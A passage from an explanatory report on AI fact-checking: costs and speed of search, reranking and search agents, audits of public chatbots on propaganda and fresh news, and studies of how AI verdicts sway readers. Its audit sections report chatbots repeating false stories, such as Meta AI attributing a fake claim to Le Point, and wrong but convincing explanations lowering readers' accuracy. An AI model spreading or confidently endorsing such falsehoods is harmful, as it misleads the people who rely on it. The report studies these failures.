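The time that reranking adds is better documented. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) timed each part of a search on a consumer computer with an Apple M5 chip and no separate graphics card. Their seven collections ranged from about 3,600 to 523,000 documents.

| Step | Typical time per query |
|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 1.1–4.3 ms |
| Turning the query into an embedding | 5–7 ms, or 19 ms for very long queries |
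| Comparing it with all stored embeddings | 0.1–12 ms |
| Merging the two lists | under 0.1 ms |
| Reranking 30 candidates | about 1,600 ms |

The reranker processed 19 query-document pairs per second. Keyword search, dense search and merging together took about 8.5 milliseconds on *SciFact*, a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts for checking claims. Reranking took almost 190 times as long. A server with a good graphics card would be much faster, but Chauhan and Agarwal expect reranking to remain the slowest step.

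Those speeds also make it impractical to rerank a whole collection. At 19 pairs per second, comparing one claim with every SciFact abstract would take four and a half minutes. For the 20.8 million Wikipedia passages that Pavlíček and colleagues searched, it would take nearly 13 days. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fact in Fragments* that, with a suitable index, the time for the first search grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size. A collection a thousand times larger therefore needs only a few more steps. Reranking time depends on the number of candidates, which the builder can fix regardless of the collection's size. Their system reranks only five candidates and keeps two.

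The builder also has to create the index before any claim arrives. Chauhan and Agarwal built a keyword index for 171,000 medical abstracts in 11.5 seconds. They estimate that embedding the same abstracts on a CPU would take 71 minutes with a small encoder and 9.7 hours with a large one. Keyword indexes took up 8 to 266 MB, and embeddings from the small encoder 6 to 803 MB. Those sizes are manageable, but embeddings for 20.8 million passages, at 768 four-byte numbers each, would need about 64 GB.

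Very large encoders can take far longer to index documents. Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, indexed about 1.3 million documents for a set of difficult search tasks. BM25 took under four minutes, while an encoder with 7 billion parameters took about 40 hours on a machine with four high-end graphics cards, partly because the test processed one document at a time. The encoder's ranking score was 17.9 out of 100, against 14.5 for BM25. A 4-billion-parameter encoder trained for this kind of search took six hours and scored 29.4, so the slowest encoder was far from the best. A news archive also has to keep indexing, because new articles arrive every day.

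### Does reranking find better evidence?

Reranking usually improves the ranking somewhat, but sometimes makes it worse. Chauhan and Agarwal scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. On SciFact, reranking raised the score of dense search from 0.720 to 0.739. Merging in keyword results instead raised it to 0.731 and added about two milliseconds. Doing both gave 0.738, no better than reranking alone.

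Results on other subjects varied widely. Reranking raised the score from 0.666 to 0.808 on COVID-19 searches, though with only 50 queries. It lowered the score from 0.595 to 0.479 on a collection where the task is to find a counter-argument. That should worry fact-checkers, since evidence that refutes a claim also disagrees with it. SciFact shows that the problem doesn't affect every set of claims, but a builder should check that the reranker isn't moving refutations down the list.

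These scores measure ranking, and the study didn't collect verdicts from a model. A better order may not change the verdicts if the judge reads all the candidates. Order matters more when the packet has room for only a few.

### Fees, tokens and delay

Commercial services charge the operator of a fact-checking system for each search and for the tokens the models read and write. The user may also have to wait for the result. Designs that split a claim into parts multiply both the cost and the wait. The system by Zheng and colleagues extracts one simple fact at a time, retrieves evidence for it, judges it, and uses the result to choose the next fact. A claim with three such facts needs eight model calls: three to extract the facts, one to decide that nothing is missing, three to judge them, and one to combine the results.

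FIRE, the 2024 system that lets a model skip the search when it is confident, shows how much a builder can save. Xie and colleagues compared it with SAFE, an older system that ran about five searches per claim whether or not the model needed them. These are the costs of checking 559 claims at 2024 prices:

| System and model | Model | Searches | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.62 |
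| FIRE, GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.31 |
| SAFE, GPT-4o mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.25 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.25 |
| FIRE without search, GPT-4o mini | $0.11 | none | 1.34 |

The paper's headline figures for FIRE are a 7.6-fold reduction in model costs and a 16.5-fold reduction in search costs. Those figures are for GPT-4o mini and compare FIRE with the average of several systems, some much more expensive than SAFE. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE's model costs were 3.1 times lower with GPT-4o mini and 1.9 times lower with GPT-4o. The two systems were similarly accurate.

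Whether searches or model calls cost more depends on the model. Searches made up 87% of SAFE's bill with GPT-4o mini but only 32% with GPT-4o. On another set of 631 claims, FIRE's model costs rose from $0.19 with GPT-4o mini to $145.66 with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, while its F1 score on false claims rose only from 0.67 to 0.69.

The remaining searches helped the smaller model. Compared with FIRE without search, they raised GPT-4o mini's F1 on false claims by 5 to 10 points out of 100 on three datasets. With GPT-4o, F1 rose by 11 points on one dataset and fell by 2 and 3 points on the other two.

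Many of FIRE's test claims came from chatbot answers and concerned common knowledge, so the models could often judge them from memory. On recent news, FIRE would probably either save much less or be less accurate.

### Cheap filters

Another way to save money is to use a cheap method to handle the easy claims and pass only the doubtful ones to a large model. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use such a filter to check statements in AI-written research reports against the retrieved sources. A small model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another runs before a large language model. The checker reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER and 87.3% on a set of scientific claims, so a cheap first step is at least compatible with good results.

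Kolli and colleagues' system, which needed a web search for only about 23% of claims after a knowledge-graph lookup, works on the same principle. The average cost per claim is:

cost = cheap step + share passed on × expensive step

If the cheap step costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, and the filter sends 20% of claims on to the expensive step, the average cost per claim is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 30% of the cost of using the expensive step every time. The filter saves money as long as it sends on fewer than 90% of claims.

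The hard part is recognising doubtful claims. Abdallah and colleagues found that the top result's score only weakly predicted whether the search had succeeded, for every type of search they tested. Chauhan and Agarwal tried to predict when dense search alone would beat the merged list, using easily computed features such as query length and the gap between the top two scores. On new collections, their predictor never did better than merging every time.

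Agreement between two different models looks more promising. In MRCD, labels were far more accurate for posts on which the language model and a confident classifier agreed than for the rest. MRCD gives the remaining posts to the small classifier, but a builder could instead send them to a stronger model or a person.

Running a second search only when the model abstains misses its confident mistakes. With Pavlíček and colleagues' single search, these made up nearly all the errors on claims labelled "not enough information".

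### A budget for 1,000 claims a day

The following example compares a single search with a search agent. The single search retrieves candidates, reranks 30 of them and gives the judge eight passages. The judge reads 4,500 tokens, including instructions, and writes 300.

The agent makes seven searches and opens two pages per claim, close to the averages for OpenFC's agent. That takes ten calls to the main model, nine to choose an action and one to give the verdict, plus two calls to a model that summarises the pages. The main model rereads everything so far at each call, so its reading grows faster than the number of steps:

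tokens read = n × b + r × n × (n − 1) / 2

Here n is the number of calls, b is the length of the instructions and claim, and r is the length of the text each step adds. With 10 calls, 500 tokens of instructions and claim, and 1,000 tokens per step, the total is 5,000 + 45,000, or 50,000 tokens. The two pages add 5,000 tokens each. Suppose the models write 2,500 tokens in total.

The example uses a price of $0.001 per search, roughly what Xie and colleagues paid in 2024. It also assumes round prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens written, which readers can replace with current ones.

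| Per 1,000 claims | Single search | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Model calls | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Tokens read | 4.5 million | 60 million |
| Tokens written | 0.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Search fees | $1.00 | $7.00 |
| Token costs | $6.00 | $72.50 |
| Total | $7.00 | $79.50 |

The agent costs about 11 times as much, which adds $72.50 a day, or roughly $26,000 a year. Reranking isn't in the table because it runs on the builder's own computer. At 1.6 seconds per claim, it would take about 27 minutes a day.

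Most of the agent's cost comes from rereading text. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for text the model had already processed, the agent's bill would fall to about $43. Halving the main model's calls to five would cut the number of tokens it reads by three quarters, from 50,000 to 12,500.

The agent is also slower. If each model call takes three seconds and each search or page visit takes one, a single search with reranking takes about 6 seconds and the agent about 45. The delay may not matter to a moderation team that can run many checks at once, but it probably will to someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

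The benefit of the extra $72.50 is much less certain than the price. In Pavlíček and colleagues' most favourable comparison, on AVeriTeC, the agent was six points more accurate than a single search. That would mean 60 more correct verdicts per 1,000 claims, at about $1.20 each. In their larger test on Wikipedia claims, the agent was 1.5 points less accurate, which would mean 15 more errors per 1,000 claims for the same extra cost.

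### When is a second stage worth paying for?

Reranking is easiest to justify when the first search returns many candidates and the judge can read only a few. It may also save money. If each passage has 500 tokens, giving the judge 8 passages instead of 30 saves 11,000 tokens per claim, or $11 a day in the example above. But a reranker can make the results worse, so the builder should first test it on a few hundred typical claims, including plenty that the evidence refutes.

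A background lookup needs little more than one model call to pick out the names and a free query to Wikipedia. It makes sense for claims that depend on established facts about people, places or organisations. MRCD's gain of one or two points gives little reason to expect much from it on breaking news, where other reports of the event are likely to help more.

A search agent suits claims that need several linked facts, such as the one about Acme's founder, and claims for which a first search found too little evidence. In the budget above, running the single search on every claim and the agent on a fifth of them would cost $22.90 a day, compared with $79.50 for running the agent on all of them.

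Whether to use the agent depends on how serious a mistake would be. The agent adds about 7 cents per claim, so if it improves accuracy by two points, each additional correct verdict costs about $3.60. A newsroom about to publish would gladly pay that, but the operator of a free chatbot might not. Confirming a gain that small takes a large test. Pavlíček and colleagues' comparison on 714 claims had a margin of error of almost four points either way, and narrowing it to two points would take about 2,400 claims.

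## How do public chatbots with search handle false stories in circulation?

In most experiments described so far, researchers chose the search tool, the evidence packet and the rules for a verdict. People who ask ChatGPT or Gemini about a rumour can't see most of these choices, and the companies can change them at any time. So journalists, fact-checkers and researchers have also tested the finished products by asking them questions and scoring the answers.

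### Foreign propaganda

In mid-July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question ("did this happen?") and one leading question that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

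One story, spread by pro-Kremlin outlets, blamed Ukraine for Russia's June shelling of a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv. The leading question was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" Every chatbot rejected the premise, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

The team put the same 30 questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the counts:

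| Tool | Responses | Didn't challenge the story at all |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First page of search links | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above the links | 62 | more than 15% |

The test was lenient for both the chatbots and the links. A page of links passed if it had one relevant result that didn't simply repeat the story, even if a user would have had to scroll past several that did. A chatbot's answer stayed out of the last column if any part of it was sound. By a stricter standard, which required a correct opening, accurate analysis and the right conclusion, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Nearly a fifth of their answers passed the lenient test but not the stricter one.

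Meta AI gave one of these mixed answers when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have seen only a false story attributed to a respectable magazine.

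The AI summaries varied too much between products for their average to be useful. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. With only 15 stories in the test, a few hard ones could explain much of the gap between chatbots and search links.

NPR also found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites about as often as those sites appeared among ordinary search links. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story. The sites may have misled the model, as misleading pages did in the laboratory tests, or those stories may have had little reliable coverage.

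### Before and after a published fact-check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found more worrying results in an analysis from August 2026. Since February, its reporters had been asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims just before publishing their own articles on them, and again afterwards.

In the first five months, they identified 39 major errors. Their list has 33 cases from before publication and six from after. One case can involve several models. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as real.

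Of the 33 earlier cases, 27 involved pictures or videos, so this test was very different from NPR's. Checking a video requires identifying what it shows and where it came from, and searching for the words of the post may not help. OpenAI also objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image files. A model that couldn't open the post might have guessed at its contents, which could explain why ChatGPT identified a fake picture of a political rally in Wigan as a car boot sale and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus.

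Publishing a fact-check often helped. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture then answered correctly, and Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to identify a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still called that image real. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

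Google replied that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The first point is fair for the 2.5 models, but the newer 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. The retest is weaker evidence because by then Gemini could find Full Fact's articles.

Full Fact found 39 errors but doesn't report how many questions it asked, so its analysis doesn't show the failure rate or how often a user would encounter such an error. It does show that some errors persist after a correction is published.

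In a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that none had. The fact-checks may not account for the whole difference, because fact-checkers may choose stories that other outlets have also covered.

### Questions about the day's news

False stories are a small part of what people ask about. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested how well chatbots answer questions about ordinary news within about a day of its publication. They collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, from February 9 to 22, 2026. They used Gemini 3 Flash to turn these into 2,100 five-option multiple-choice questions, which six models answered with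 search on.

They also wrote questions with a false premise, based on four days of US and Canadian news. One article reported that, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The false-premise question asked for the Heritage Foundation's figure instead. The correct choice was "insufficient information to answer", but 53% was also an option.

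These are the results, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary questions | False-premise questions | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 19 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | not tested | not tested |

The results in the first column are impressive for news only hours old, although the answer options helped. When the team removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

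The low scores on false premises don't mean that GPT-5 would repeat four out of five hoaxes. A model that answered "53%" gave a real figure with the wrong source, a much smaller mistake than blaming Ukraine for a Russian attack. The researchers had also just invented these premises, so no one had published corrections. Still, people often misremember who said something, and a chatbot that accepts the error will reinforce it. Noticing a problem isn't enough either. Claude flagged 78% of the false premises but chose the right answer only 46% of the time.

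Every model did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79% compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi but often relied on English pages with different details. For instance, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources gave 10–12%, and models answered with the English figure. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

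Part of this gap may come from the test's design. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. The BBC's Hindi service also covers more local news, which was harder in every language. But a Hindi speaker checking a local rumour would face the same shortage of local sources.

Across all languages, Suzgun and colleagues attributed 71.5% of the errors to searches that found nothing useful or found a related page with different details, and only 3.3% to misreading the correct source.

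### Why the audits disagree

Timing is a more likely reason than question wording for the many errors Full Fact found. Full Fact asked its questions before its own articles were available, whereas some of NPR's stories had been circulating for months, which gave news outlets time to cover them. The wording should have made Full Fact's questions easier, because they were all neutral, while half of NPR's were leading.

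Results can depend heavily on which claims are tested. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard warned that this volume of text was distorting chatbots' answers.

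The following month, a smaller audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of only 5%, or 21 of 416 answers. Researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, five were about obscure details from Pravda stories, and three were about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. Only 34 answers cited a Pravda site, all to questions in the first two groups, and four of those used the site to support a false claim.

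According to the study, chatbots draw on such sites when reliable sources haven't covered a subject, a gap known as a data void. This fits the laboratory finding that a search may return nothing to refute an invented event. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a detail nobody else has written about. The study also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. But its own 13 questions are also too few to establish a general rate.

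How refusals are counted can reverse a trend. NewsGuard compared ten chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025, and beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reproduces its main figures. The last three rows below are calculated from the first two, since NewsGuard classifies every response as a repeated falsehood, a refusal or a debunk.

| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
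| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Failed, if refusals count as failures | 49% | 35% |
| Repeated the false claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard correctly reported in its headline that the chatbots' rate of false information had nearly doubled. But the chatbots also debunked more claims, and their failure rate fell if refusals count as failures.

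Refusals also explain most of a more recent gap. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, and these refusals count as failures, so the figures do not mean that they repeated the falsehoods twice as often.

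Results can also change quickly. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. Such a large change in one month is probably partly due to the choice of claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time in January, but it used only ten claims, so a single hard one could change the rate considerably. Companies also fix the failures they hear about. After NPR shared its failed questions with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them.

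These audits rarely test chatbots with search turned off, so they don't isolate its effect. NPR, for example, found that chatbots with web access debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, but the same chatbots might have done better or worse without it. NewsGuard's yearly comparison doesn't isolate the effect either. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that, between the two audits, companies gave chatbots web access and also made them less likely to refuse. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* partly attributes the increase to unreliable web pages, which is plausible, but the audit couldn't separate their effect from that of fewer refusals.

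Suzgun and colleagues compared chatbots with and without search. Without it, accuracy on US and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. The drop shows how much chatbots need search to answer questions about new events, but the questions had true premises. For false stories, the best evidence on search still comes from laboratory experiments, such as the tests on PolitiFact claims with and without search.

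### What a verdict does to its reader

People may believe a wrong verdict or distrust a correct one, so a chatbot's accuracy doesn't fully determine how well informed its users are. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using 80 online workers and an early version of ChatGPT. Each person judged 20 difficult claims, half of them true. Some saw only the claims, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, and some saw an explanation ChatGPT wrote from those passages. The explanations gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

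These were the readers' own scores:

| What readers saw | All claims | ChatGPT was right | ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall, ChatGPT's explanations helped readers as much as the passages did and took 60% less time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than people who had no help. Many readers said the explanations were convincing, especially those that quoted a passage.

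These figures also show how accurate the explanations must be to beat the passages. If p is the share of explanations that are right, the two do equally well when:

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.70. A current chatbot with good search may well be right more often than that, so its readers could be better informed on average than people who read the sources themselves. The chatbot's readers would also be more exposed to the errors it still makes.

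Si and colleagues showed readers one explanation of why the claim was true and another of why it was false. This reduced their reliance on wrong explanations but made them no more accurate overall than the passages alone did. Showing the passages with a single explanation didn't improve accuracy over the passages alone either.

Another early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 helped people tell true political headlines from false ones. It showed 2,159 Americans 20 true and 20 false headlines. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the false headlines. Of the true ones, it confirmed only three, called four false and was unsure about 13. On average, its answers didn't significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks by people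 improved this by 18 points.

The harm came when ChatGPT called true headlines false, which lowered belief in them by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about false headlines, which raised belief in them by about 9 points. The second result rests on only two headlines, but it suggests that readers may take "not enough information" as a sign that a story could well be true. A system that abstains should probably explain what it searched for and didn't find.

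In a newer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news headlines with pictures in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot that had Google search raised their accuracy by an average of 21 points. Before the study, the researchers had removed six items that the chatbot misjudged, so the result shows the benefit of help that is nearly always right.

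After each discussion, the participants judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fake items. They may have come to depend on the chatbot, but the study had no comparison group without it, and tiredness may also have played a part. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by a smaller amount that could be due to chance.

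Giving readers a way to check an answer doesn't fully solve the problem. In an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot with a warm conversational style, specifically when it was wrong.

Links are also a poor guide to accuracy. Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and was right 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a source in 85% of its answers and was right 94% of the time. NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.
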